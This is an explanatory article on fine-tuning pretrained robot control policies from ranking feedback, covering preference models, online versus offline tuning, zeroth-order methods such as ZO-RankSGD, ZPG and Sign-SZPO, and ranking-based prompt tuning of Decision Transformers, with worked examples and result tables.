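# Tuning a pretrained control policy online with preference-ranking queries, and what the query budget allows

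## Pretrained control policies, rankings and the oracle that supplies them

A control policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walking machine or the player in a video game. Engineers often pretrain a policy to copy recorded behaviour, much of it from people steering a robot by hand, and then adjust it to a new task or a particular user's wishes. One way to adjust it is to let the policy act several times, show a person the results and ask which ones they like better. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of learning practical for deep networks in 2017. All the new information about the goal comes from the person's rankings, because the person gives no demonstrations and writes no formula for the goal.

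### Trajectories, rewards and a bowl

At each time step the agent is in some state (the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, or in practice camera images of them) and takes an action. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, or rollout, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

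This presupposes that somebody can write the reward function. Suppose a robot arm moves a bowl of soup from a table to a stove, and a tall jar now stands in between, so the arm should carry the bowl over it. If the designer rewards height at every time step, the return keeps growing for as long as the arm holds the bowl in the air, so the best policy never puts it down. Rewarding only the highest point of the path avoids that, but favours swinging the bowl up to the limit of the arm's reach. So the designer adds penalties for tilting the bowl, touching the jar and moving slowly, and must then choose a weight for each and find a way to measure each from camera images. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for setting a table, which includes the arrangement of the cutlery, care with the plates, speed, and not pointing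 a knife at anybody.

Ranking is much easier than writing a reward. Someone who could not write the reward can still watch five recordings of the arm and point to the best. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) likewise argue against asking people for scores, because an exact score can take a lot of mental effort or expert knowledge, while ranking comes more naturally.

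The bowl example comes from a real experiment, though the jar is an addition. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started from a policy that could already bring a simulated bowl to a stove, and steered it towards higher paths by selecting the preferred runs from each batch. In that simulation the ranker was a program that sorted the successful runs by the greatest height of the bowl while the arm held it, so somebody had already written down the preference in about one line of code. The experiment is evidence about what a policy can learn from rankings, but it doesn't show that this reward was hard to write.

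Studying the gap between a written reward and human judgement requires human participants. In *Residual Reward Models*, a 2025 robotics paper, five volunteers compared pairs of segments, with each segment's programmed return shown on the screen as a tiebreaker. In one kind of comparison, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

### Pretraining by imitation

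The simplest form of pretraining is behavioural cloning. Someone collects expert trajectories, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as choosing the policy π that maximises

Σᵢ Σₕ log π(action at step h of trajectory i | state at step h of trajectory i),

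which is the total log-probability that the policy gives to the actions the expert took. No reward appears anywhere in it.

A policy for one task typically needs 100 to 200 human demonstrations, according to *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a method for tuning such policies with preferences. General-purpose robot models use far more. One of the datasets used for *CogACT2* (2026) contributes 946,507 episodes, or 2,376 hours of robot motion.

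Imitation reproduces what the recordings contain, including habits that nobody chose. If every demonstrator carried the bowl at about 15 centimetres, the policy will too, and the objective above does not distinguish habits from requirements. In FDPP's examples, the arm should now avoid a certain region, or the user would rather have blocks side by side than in a shaky stack. In both cases the policy is competent at the old task, but the demonstrations contain no information about the new preference.

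### Three kinds of pretrained policy

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats control as sequence prediction, much as a language model predicts the next word. Each time step consists of the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. The policy therefore needs recordings that include rewards, which a behavioural clone does not. The network learns to predict the recorded action. At run time, the operator enters a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent collects it. *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) added a trajectory prompt, which consists of a few short excerpts from demonstrations of the task, placed before the agent's recent history. In a new task, the excerpts total at most 15 time steps, which is enough to identify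 the task but too little to copy from. One network can then perform many tasks with no change to its weights.

A diffusion policy generates actions by removing noise. During training, the network learns to predict the random noise added to a recorded action sequence, given the noisy sequence and the current observation. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its prediction until a clean action sequence remains. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adopted this technique because demonstrators often do the same task in different ways. When an arm has to get behind a block to push it, some people go left and others go right, and a network that learns the average of the two drives straight into the block. A diffusion policy can represent both routes and produces one of them in each run. Flow policies are similar but learn a velocity that carries noise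 to actions. Preference tuning needs different trajectories to rank, and the random start lets the same policy produce them in the same situation.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction ("put the bowl on the stove") and output robot actions. They build on networks trained on images and text from the web, but differ in how they produce actions. *NF-VLA* (2026) contrasts RT-2, which writes actions as text tokens, with π0, which attaches a flow-based "action expert" to the language model. Rho and colleagues' bowl policy, π0.5, is both a vision-language-action model and a flow policy. It plans ten actions at a time, carries out five, and plans again.

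### The ranking oracle

A ranking query is one request to put a set of trajectories in order, wholly or in part, and a ranking oracle is whatever answers it. In optimisation theory, where the term originated, an oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings are hidden from the algorithm; the term does not imply that the answers are correct. The oracle may be a person, like the volunteers above, a program that stands in for a person by reading a hidden reward, or another model. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated arm by how far the task had progressed, and no human served as the oracle.

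Tang and colleagues define the most common form of answer. An (m,k)-ranking oracle receives m candidates and returns the best k in order. Suppose the arm has carried the bowl five times and the oracle answers a (5,3) query with (1, 3, 2). Run 1 was the best, followed by run 3 and then run 2. Runs 4 and 5 were both worse than run 2, but the answer does not rank them against each other.

Such an answer breaks down into pairs. Run 1 beats four others, run 3 beats three of the rest and run 2 beats two, which makes nine of the ten pairs possible with five candidates. In general, ranking the best k of m candidates gives km − (k² + k)/2 pairs. A pairwise comparison is the (2,1) case and gives one pair. Some methods ask for less and want only the best few as an unordered set; naming runs 1 and 3 as the best two of five gives six pairs. Nine pairs from one answer are worth less than nine separate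 comparisons, because they share candidates and come from a single act of judgement.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes longer rankings as more of a burden on annotators but richer in information. When several candidates look nearly alike, a person may be unable to rank them all.

### From hidden utilities to probabilities

Rankers are not perfectly consistent, so most methods need a model of how preferences turn into answers. The usual choice for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every trajectory has a hidden utility u, a number for how much the ranker likes it, and that the ranker prefers A to B with probability

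P(A ≻ B) = exp u(A) / (exp u(A) + exp u(B)).

In control problems, u is usually the sum of an unknown reward over the steps of the segment, so fitting the model to people's answers gives an estimate of the reward function.

Suppose the five bowl runs have made-up utilities of 2 for run 1, 1 for run 3, 0 for run 2, and −1 each for runs 4 and 5. The ranker then prefers run 1 to run 3 with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73, so about one answer in four favors run 3 despite its lower utility. The probability depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change it.

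The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. The ranker picks a favourite from all the candidates, each with a probability proportional to exp u, sets it aside, and picks again from what remains. For the answer (1, 3, 2) the three picks have probabilities

7.39 / 11.84 × 2.72 / 4.45 × 1 / 1.74 = 0.62 × 0.61 × 0.58 ≈ 0.22.

For a complete ranking, the same selection continues to the end of the list. Runs 4 and 5 have equal utilities, so the full orders 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 each have probability 0.11, half that of the partial ranking 1, 3, 2. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

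Both models assume a single hidden utility, so everything the ranker cares about has to fit on one scale. Torne and colleagues, who worked with human annotators, doubt that it does. If one run is faster and the other is safer, there is no stable answer to which is better overall. They let annotators name their own criteria and compare the runs on each one separately, and the resulting policies beat methods with sparse rewards or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. Their method also changes how the policy uses the feedback, so the single scale may not account for the whole difference.

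The other assumption is that noise is independent, so each answer is drawn separately, with probabilities that depend only on the utilities. *RoDiF* (2026), on tuning diffusion policies with unreliable labels, lists ways in which human feedback on robots departs from this, including accidental flips, disagreement between annotators, and criteria that drift over a session. The assumption is also doubtful for rankings that contain duplicates. If one list contains ten copies of run 1 and ten copies of run 3, then under Plackett-Luce, pairing off the copies gives ten independent votes on which run is better from a single query, whereas a person who noticed that the copies were identical would decide only once. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) derives large savings in queries from this property of the model, but concedes that no human evaluator is likely to behave that way.

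Some methods do not depend on the noise model. Tang and colleagues define an oracle that sorts without error, and Rho and colleagues never estimate a utility, but both assume that a utility exists. This assumption is exactly true when the ranker is a program sorting by bowl height, which may partly explain why a simulated result looks clean.

### Online and offline tuning

The terms "online" and "offline" conflate three questions: whether the policy generates new behaviour during tuning, whether anyone requests new labels, and whether the policy changes between requests. Papers differ on which of these they use as the criterion. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), which studies language models, says the major difference is that an online algorithm can query the preference oracle again during training. *Towards a Unified View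 of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says the field has no unified definition. It classifies tuning as online when the policy keeps generating new outputs and a reward model, fitted once and then frozen, scores them, because it treats the reward model as part of the environment. Others call the same procedure offline because no new labels are collected.

As published, FDPP trains a reward model on people's labels of a robot policy's early rollouts, then trains the policy against that model, so the policy produces new behaviour without new labels. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does the opposite, collecting new labels on a stored bank of simulated trajectories. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) has the current model generate a single batch of outputs, which is labelled before training begins.

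Tuning is strictly online only if the changing policy produces new behaviour, the oracle ranks that behaviour, and the policy changes before the next ranking request. Offline tuning uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour and labels.

| Procedure | New behaviour during tuning | New labels during tuning | Policy changes between requests | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored runs with stored labels | no | no | no | offline |
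| One batch from the starting policy, with all labels in place before training | no | no | no | offline |
| Stored runs, new queries | no | yes | not necessarily | mixed |
| Frozen reward model, policy keeps practising | yes | no | no further requests | mixed |
| Repeated rounds of running, ranking and updating | yes | yes | yes | online |

The second row belongs where it is, even though the policy itself produced the data, because the data stop changing when tuning starts. If the policy then moves away from its starting point, the data include no rankings of its new behavior.

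Online tuning can be done in batches. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) distinguishes updating after every new sample from a batched form, in which the model collects a large set of samples and trains on it at length. Robot work mostly resembles the batched form. Rho and colleagues ran the simulated arm 40 times, trained for 3,000 steps on the outcome, and ran it 40 more times. The Decision Transformer is usually classed as "offline reinforcement learning", but this term describes how the policy first learned from recordings, and such a policy can still be tuned online.

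The owner's answer about the five recordings, such as (1, 3, 2), contains no number to maximise, so the first question is how it can change a network's weights or the prompt given to it. Owners tire and robots are slow, so the second question is how much a policy can learn from ten rankings, or from a few hundred. The third is whether running the robot again and asking for new rankings works better than tuning on existing recordings and labels, when both methods have equal access to data.

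## Improving a policy from rankings alone

Suppose the five bowl runs had come from five slightly different versions of the policy instead of one policy with a random start. The answer (1, 3, 2) would then show which changes had helped. An engineer could shift the policy's weights towards the changes behind runs 1 and 3 and away from those behind runs 4 and 5, without knowing why the owner preferred some runs to others. Tang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, and proved that it converges if the rankings are correct.

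Neural networks normally learn by following a gradient, which lists how fast the objective changes with each parameter. Software computes the gradient from the objective's formula, but there is no formula when the objective is a person's taste. Zeroth-order (ZO) methods estimate the gradient from the objective's values at nearby points. ZO-RankSGD needs only the order of those values.

### One round, step by step

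Let x be the list of d numbers to tune. These may be the weights of a policy, or numbers fed into a frozen one, such as the prompt of a Decision Transformer. Let f(x) be the ranker's hidden score, with lower scores better. One round then goes like this:

1. Draw m random perturbations ξ₁, …, ξₘ. Each is a list of d numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Run the m versions x + μξᵢ, where the small number μ sets the size of the changes.
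3. Ask an (m,k) oracle to rank the runs.
4. Turn the answer into a graph, with one node per version and an arrow from i to j wherever the answer implies that i beat j.
5. For each arrow, subtract the winner's perturbation from the loser's, and average the results to get g.
6. Replace x with x − ηg, where η is the step size.

Loser minus winner points uphill, towards worse scores, so subtracting it moves the policy downhill.

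Each run appears in several arrows, so the average reduces to a weighted sum of the perturbations. The j-th best run gets weight 2j − m − 1, each unranked run gets weight k, and the sum is divided by the number of arrows. For the bowl answer (1, 3, 2), the weights after division are −4/9 for run 1, −2/9 for run 3, and 3/9 each for runs 4 and 5. Run 2 gets zero because it lost to two runs and beat two.

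### A worked example

Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂², start at (1, 1), where f is 2, and set μ to 0.1.

| Version | Perturbation | Parameters tried | f | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1.1, 1) | 2.21 | 3 |
| B | (0, −1) | (1, 0.9) | 1.81 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0.9, 1.1) | 2.02 | 2 |

The oracle returns only the order B, C, A. This order gives three pairwise differences, A − B = (1, 1), C − B = (−1, 2) and A − C = (2, −1). They sum to (2, 2), so their average is (0.67, 0.67), which points in the same direction as the true gradient at (1, 1), (2, 2). Moving against this average with a step size of 0.3 takes the parameters to (0.8, 0.8) and lowers f from 2 to 1.28.

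The estimate matched perfectly by luck. If C's perturbation had been (1, 1), the estimate would have been (0.67, 1.33), about 18 degrees off. Tang and colleagues prove that, averaged over random perturbations, the estimate's inner product with the true gradient is at least the gradient's length minus an error proportional to μ. So wherever the gradient is nonzero, the average step goes downhill if the perturbations are small enough.

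The estimate's length, however, depends little on how steep the slope is. An oracle sorting by 100 × f would give the same ranking and therefore the same estimate, so the step size has to be set some other way.

### The convergence bound

After T rounds, with suitable choices of η and μ, the smallest gradient that the algorithm has met along the way has an expected length of order

√(d / T).

Keeping the same bound with ten times as many parameters therefore takes ten times as many rounds, and halving the bound takes four times as many. T is the number of rankings, and each ranking requires m runs of the robot.

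The proof assumes that every ranking is correct, that f has a lowest possible value, and that f is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate. Smoothness may not hold in robotics, where a tiny change in the weights can make the arm knock over the jar instead of clearing it, causing the score to jump. The proof also guarantees only a small gradient, which can occur at a good policy, at a mediocre one that no small change improves, or in a flat region where every policy fails in the same way.

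### Ten ranked runs against the best of a hundred

A single comparison gives a usable direction, and longer rankings make it less noisy. Tang and colleagues bound the noise by a term of order d/(km), a term of order d/k, and a part that no choice of m or k removes. The d/(km) term reflects the number of pairs and shrinks as m or k grows. The d/k term arises because pairs share candidates, and only a larger k reduces it.

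Ranking all of 10 candidates and picking the best 1 of 100 both give km = 100, so their d/(km) terms are equal. The d/k term is d/10 for the full ranking and d for the single pick, which favors the full ranking even though it gives only 45 pairs and the single pick gives 99. The full ranking also did better on two test functions with 100 parameters each.

This happens because all 99 pairs contain the same winner. Their average is the mean of the 99 losing perturbations, which is close to zero, minus the winner's perturbation, so it depends almost entirely on one random perturbation. The winner's perturbation points somewhat downhill, but it also moves every other parameter at random, and nothing averages those movements out. In the full ranking of ten, the random movements partly cancel, and their variance is about a sixth as large.

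The bound exaggerates the difference, because the best of a hundred also tends to lie further downhill. On a straight slope, the ratio of downhill movement to random movement in any other direction is roughly 2.8 for ranking all ten and 2.5 for picking the best of a hundred. The full ranking therefore gives a modestly better direction, and it needs only a tenth of the runs. People may still prefer picking a favourite from a larger set to sorting ten videos, and Tang and colleagues leave the best m and k for human rankers as an open question.

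### Policy search in a simulator

Tang and colleagues tested the method on three control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a reaching arm, a swimmer and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The policies were linear, so each was a table of weights that multiplies the observations, with 24, 18 and 108 weights respectively. Every round used a (5,5) query, a full ranking of five episodes. A program ranked the episodes by the simulator's reward, and the policies had no pretraining.

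The main baseline was CMA-ES, a standard search method that also uses only ranks. It samples candidates and reshapes its sampling distribution around the better ones. ZO-RankSGD outperformed it by a wide margin on all three tasks, and did about as well as a zeroth-order method that received the exact rewards of five episodes per round. In these tasks, then, replacing the five rewards with their order made little difference to performance.

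Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, had earlier estimated gradients from pairwise comparisons. Each comparison gives one bit, a plus or minus sign for one random direction, and one-bit compressed sensing reconstructs the gradient from many of these bits. If only s of the d parameters matter much, far fewer comparisons are needed, because their number grows with s and only logarithmically with d. Tang and colleagues found that the sparsity assumption hurt performance on test functions where it did not hold, and they removed it from their implementation.

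With five runs per round, the pairwise method gets four independent comparisons, while a full ranking gives ten overlapping ones. The pairwise method needs eleven runs to get ten independent comparisons. On the MuJoCo tasks, the ten overlapping comparisons that ZO-RankSGD gets from ranking five runs were more useful than four independent comparisons but less useful than ten.

### Perturbation size and ranking mistakes

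The bound improves as μ shrinks. If μ in the worked example were 0.001, the three values would be about 2.002, 1.998 and 2.000. A scripted oracle would still sort them correctly, but a person watching three nearly identical robot runs would be guessing. Tang and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest μ at which people can still see the differences.

The perturbation size μ can also be too large. In the worked example, C's perturbation runs at right angles to the slope, and C scores slightly above 2 only because the function curves upwards. With μ above 2, that curvature pushes C into last place, and the estimate becomes (−0.67, 1.33), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. A perturbation has to be large enough for the ranker to tell the policies apart but small enough that curvature doesn't distort the ranking, and such a size may not exist for a given task.

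Mistakes in the ranking do limited damage if they are random. If a ranker gets a quarter of all pairwise comparisons wrong by chance, the average estimate keeps its direction and loses half its length. Tang and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the scores before sorting. ZO-RankSGD tolerated the noise about as well as the method that used the noisy scores directly, and better on one of the two functions. They have no theorem for this case, though, and their simulation covers only random mistakes. A ranker who consistently favours the run shown first, or whose criteria drift during the session, would change the estimate's direction.

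### Line searches and large networks

A ranking doesn't indicate how far to step, so Tang and colleagues propose a line search. After estimating the direction, the algorithm tries several step sizes and the oracle picks the best result. In the worked example, steps of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 give scores of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.72. The oracle picks 1.2, which does far better than the fixed step of 0.3. The current policy is also among the candidates, and if it wins, the user knows the round brought no progress. The line search adds three runs to the three already ranked, and a second question to the owner, in every round. In the MuJoCo tests, Tang and colleagues dropped it and instead shrank both the step and the perturbations over time.

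The number of parameters is a harder problem. ZO-RankSGD still made progress on test functions with 10,000 parameters, where CMA-ES became impractical because it has to maintain a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. But by the √(d/T) bound, 10,000 parameters need a hundred times as many rounds as 100 do, which is too many for a person to rank, though not for a program.

One remedy is to tune fewer numbers. In the only test with human rankers, Tang and colleagues left an image generator, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and tuned the 576 random numbers it starts from. They ranked the images themselves, six at a time, for 10 to 20 rounds. The examples they show have better hands and eyes and follow the written prompt more closely. With d = 576 and T = 20, √(d/T) is above 5, so the theory guarantees little for so short a session. This version of the algorithm also kept the best image from each round as a candidate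 for the next, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best of many images.

### When luck affects the ranking

The theory behind ZO-RankSGD assumes that the oracle ranks policies, but a person sees only one run of each. If the bowl starts closer to the stove in one run, or the diffusion policy draws favorable noise, a worse policy can produce the better run. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) raises this objection to ZO-RankSGD and proposes an algorithm, ZPG, that accounts for both lucky runs and inconsistent judges.

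ZPG perturbs the policy in one random direction v per round. It runs the old and new versions N times each, forms N pairs, and shows each pair to M judges. The share of judges who prefer the new run estimates a probability, which ZPG converts into a difference in utility by inverting the preference model. Under Bradley-Terry, if 73 of 100 judges prefer the new run, the estimated difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. ZPG averages these differences over the N pairs, multiplies the average by d/μ, and steps that far along v, or backwards if the average is negative. Unlike ZO-RankSGD, it estimates the gradient's size as well as its direction.

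With runs of H steps, the expected squared length of the gradient after T rounds is of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N.

The first term is standard in zeroth-order search. The second comes from the finite number of judges, and the third from the finite number of runs. Small perturbations are a problem here even if the judges perceive differences perfectly, because the factor d/μ magnifies every error in the estimated difference. Zhang and Ying therefore keep μ moderate and tie it to the numbers of judges and runs.

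The guarantee requires on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the squared gradient below ε. For the reaching arm's 24 weights, d⁸ alone is about 110 billion. In the same terms, ZO-RankSGD's bound is d/ε rankings. Nearly all of the difference comes from handling uncertainty. Of the eight powers of d, one comes from the number of rounds, three from repeated runs and four from repeated judging. Both guarantees lead only to a point where the gradient is small. The larger bound covers the worst case, and experiments have succeeded with far fewer answers.

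The first of those experiments still used a million answers per update, from 1,000 simulated judges for each of 1,000 pairs. Zhang and Ying ran it on a 5 × 5 grid world in which each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.4, using a policy with 100 parameters. ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for a method that first fits a reward model. In a second experiment with a different model of the judges, cutting the number of judges per pair to 100 lowered ZPG's return only from 2.13 to 2.02.

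### One comparison per update

Converting votes into utilities requires knowing how the judge's choices depend on utility, which nobody knows for real people. Zhang and Ying's newer algorithm, in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), does not require this. It takes a majority vote on whether the perturbed policy is better, then moves the policy a set distance along the perturbation if the vote says yes and in the opposite direction if it says no. It assumes only that a larger difference in return makes the better option more likely to win.

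Their analysis also quantifies the limit on small perturbations. The judge may fail to identify the better of two policies if their values differ by less than a threshold, which depends on the judge and on how many runs of each policy it sees at once. The threshold shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of that number. As the policy improves and the slope flattens, a perturbation of fixed size changes the value less. Eventually the change falls below the threshold, and tuning stalls near the optimum.

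Zhang and Ying started every method in their experiments from the same behavioural clone, trained on expert data, so theirs are the closest of these tests to tuning a pretrained policy. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and therefore more than 4,000 weights. Each update used a single comparison between two runs, which a program ranked by their simulator returns with some randomness. The randomness followed the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model in one condition and a straight line in the other. The straight line violated the assumptions of several methods.

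| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The numbers are average final returns. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Online DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, using a formula developed for language models. The evolution strategy mutates the policy and keeps whichever version the oracle prefers. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was used here to maximise a learned reward.

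Both zeroth-order methods did far better than the rest, and Sign-SZPO's performance dropped only slightly when the judge's behaviour changed. The policy trained on a learned reward learned to score well on the reward model, but its true return fell below that of the clone it started from. A method that must first fit a reward network is at a serious disadvantage with only one comparison per update, so the last row is weak evidence against reward models in general.

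The table is better evidence that a policy with thousands of weights can be tuned from rankings, at least if it starts out competent. Zhang and Ying attribute the success with so few answers partly to the simulator, in which the same actions lead to nearly the same result each time. A single run is therefore a fair sample of the policy. Camera-guided robots handling soup are less predictable, so a single run would be a less reliable sample.

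### Simpler updates and fewer rounds

Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities*, simplifies the update. The algorithm averages the perturbations of the best quarter of the candidates, subtracts the average of the worst quarter, and steps in the resulting direction. Ye compares this with building ZO-RankSGD's graph, whose number of arrows grows with the square of the number of candidates. The saving is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the weights given earlier make the graph unnecessary.

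Ye's theorem shows that the method needs on the order of d/ε² evaluations to bring the squared length of the gradient below ε, which matches the best known results for methods that see the noisy values themselves. The theorem allows for randomness in the scores, but only if all candidates in a ranking share the same random draw. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where every version can start from the same state with the same random seed. On a physical robot, someone would have to return the bowl to exactly the same place before each candidate's run.

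In an independent test, ZO-RankSGD's advantage over CMA-ES depended on a limit on the number of feedback rounds. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, ran both on two small regression problems with 6 and 9 parameters, using a program that ranked candidates by their computed loss. When they limited both candidates (489 and 681) and feedback rounds (16), CMA-ES finished about five times as far from the optimum as ZO-RankSGD on one problem and three times as far on the other. Without the limit on rounds, but with the same limit on candidates, CMA-ES used 54 and 68 rounds and finished 55 and 33 times closer to the optimum than ZO-RankSGD.

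If the owner will watch hundreds of runs but only in 16 sittings, ZO-RankSGD is the better method. If the owner is happy to answer many short questions, CMA-ES may do better, at least with so few parameters.

Pan and colleagues also get more information from each ranking by trying perturbations in opposite pairs. In the worked example, curvature could be mistaken for slope. On a quadratic function, however, curvature adds the same amount to the score of a perturbation and of its opposite. Suppose that +p scores higher than +q, while −p scores lower than −q. Curvature alone cannot explain both results, so the slope along p must be greater than the slope along q. Under the limits on both candidates and rounds, a method built on such reversals finished at 37% and 65% of ZO-RankSGD's distance from the optimum. But where curvature is strong enough relative to the slope, even a complete ranking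 is, in the worst case, no more useful than knowing which member of each opposite pair scored higher.

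## Tuning the prompt of a frozen policy

A ranking-based search has fewer numbers to tune if it freezes the policy's weights and adjusts a small input to the network instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking*, did this with a Prompting Decision Transformer, whose input begins with a short excerpt from a demonstration of the task. They used ZO-RankSGD to adjust the numbers in the excerpt.

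### From a demonstration to a tuned prompt

One test agent is a simulated four-legged ant that must run in a particular direction. The ant's observations don't include the direction, so the network has to infer it from the prompt. Each time step in the prompt has 27 numbers for the state, eight for the action (one per joint) and one for the return-to-go. The prompt covers five steps, so it contains 5 × 36 = 180 numbers, which ZO-RankSGD tunes as a single list. In each round, the frozen network is run with 15 noisy copies of the list, one at a time. A program scores each copy, and ZO-RankSGD uses the order of the scores to update the original list.

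The final list then serves as the prompt for every test run. Hu and colleagues say the tuned numbers make up about 0.03% of the network's parameters, which implies roughly 600,000 weights for the ant's network. That is far smaller than a vision-language-action model with billions of weights, and they list larger agents as future work.

A tuned prompt may describe something the ant could not do. The noise changes states and actions separately, so the second state may no longer follow from the first state and action. The prompt starts as a demonstration, but after a few updates it is only an adjustable input, which the network accepts because it takes any list of the right length.

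### Two ranking functions and no human ranker

Hu and colleagues used two formulas to decide which prompts were better. The offline one needs stored trajectories from the target task. It puts the perturbed prompt x in front of them and measures how far the frozen policy's actions are from the recorded ones:

f(x) = average of (recorded action − policy's action given x)².

The online formula scores a perturbed prompt by running the policy with it in the simulator and negating the return, so lower is better.

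In both cases a program computed exact values and sorted them. No person did any ranking in the experiments. Hu and colleagues treat human preference as equivalent to higher reward and list human-in-the-loop use as future work. The "preference ranking" in the title refers to the algorithm's input, which is an order.

The offline formula is especially unlike a preference, because it measures agreement with recordings, which nobody could judge by watching a robot. Backpropagation through the frozen network would also give its exact gradient, so ranking discards available information. Hu and colleagues avoid backpropagation to save memory. Their offline experiments show that the order of 15 losses is enough to improve a prompt somewhat, but they are little evidence about learning a person's taste. The online formula is closer to a preference, because a person could watch the 15 runs and rank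 them.

### Small gains over the untuned policy

The main experiments cover four families of simulated tasks. In Cheetah-dir, a two-legged runner has to go forwards or backwards. In Cheetah-vel, it has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 and is penalized for missing it, so scores are negative. Ant-dir uses a simulated ant, and in Meta-World reach a robot arm has to move to a point in space. Hu and colleagues held out five tasks in each of the last three families for testing, and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

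| Task family | Untuned prompt | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning, offline | Prompt tuning, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | 934.6 ± 4.4 | 936.9 ± 4.8 | 941.5 ± 3.2 | 940.8 ± 2.3 |
| Cheetah-vel | −43.5 ± 3.4 | −40.1 ± 3.8 | −39.5 ± 3.7 | −39.5 ± 3.3 |
| Ant-dir | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 425.2 ± 8.6 | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 426.2 ± 4.7 |
| Meta-World reach | 469.8 ± 29.9 | 478.1 ± 27.8 | 472.5 ± 29.0 | 472.2 ± 29.3 |

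The average gain over the untuned policy is about 5 points on 445, or roughly 1%. This average mixes very different scales, and on Cheetah-vel alone the penalty shrinks by 9%. The gain on the reaching task is only a tenth of the spread. Cheetah-dir has the clearest gain relative to its spread, but it has only two tasks, forwards and backwards, and the policy trained on both. The evidence about new tasks is therefore suggestive at best, since it consists of gains of 4 points on Cheetah-vel and 8 on Ant-dir, each from three seeds.

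Having a prompt matters far more than tuning it. A version of the network without prompts scored 110.5 on Ant-dir. An untuned prompt raised the score to 420.2, and tuning added another 8 points.

Prompt tuning and full fine-tuning performed about equally well when both had plenty of data from the target task. With only 32 to 256 samples, prompt tuning was consistently better. In one Cheetah-vel test, the score under full fine-tuning fell below −120 early on and never quite caught up with the score under prompt tuning. Full fine-tuning on a few samples can badly distort the network's 600,000 weights, whereas prompt tuning leaves them unchanged.

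A second set of experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behaviour, to test whether a little expert data could improve a mediocre policy. Hu and colleagues pretrained on recordings from a policy with about a third of an expert's score, then tuned on fewer than 256 expert samples. The untuned policy averaged 62.0 over three walking and hopping robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Tuning raised the average by about one point, to 63.1 for prompt tuning with the offline formula, 62.8 for prompt tuning with the online formula, and 63.2 for full fine-tuning.

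### How far a few rankings can move a prompt

The most informative experiment varied the starting prompt. Hu and colleagues took the first, middle and last 256 trajectories from the complete record of an agent learning the Cheetah-vel test tasks, and called these sets random, medium and expert. They drew starting prompts from each set, and separately used each set as the stored data for the offline formula.

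| Data behind the rankings | Expert prompt | Medium prompt | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −42.1 ± 1.3 | −42.7 ± 6.3 | −49.9 ± 1.6 |
| Medium | −41.4 ± 0.8 | −42.9 ± 5.6 | −50.3 ± 1.9 |
| Random | −41.2 ± 0.8 | −42.1 ± 6.3 | −50.4 ± 1.9 |

The policy scores about −42 after tuning from an expert or medium prompt, and about −50 after tuning from a random one. This 8-point gap is twice what tuning gained on this task in the main experiment. Even after tuning, the policy that started from a random prompt did worse than the untuned policy in that experiment, which scored −43.5. Hu and colleagues explain that large changes to the prompt are difficult with a limited number of oracle queries.

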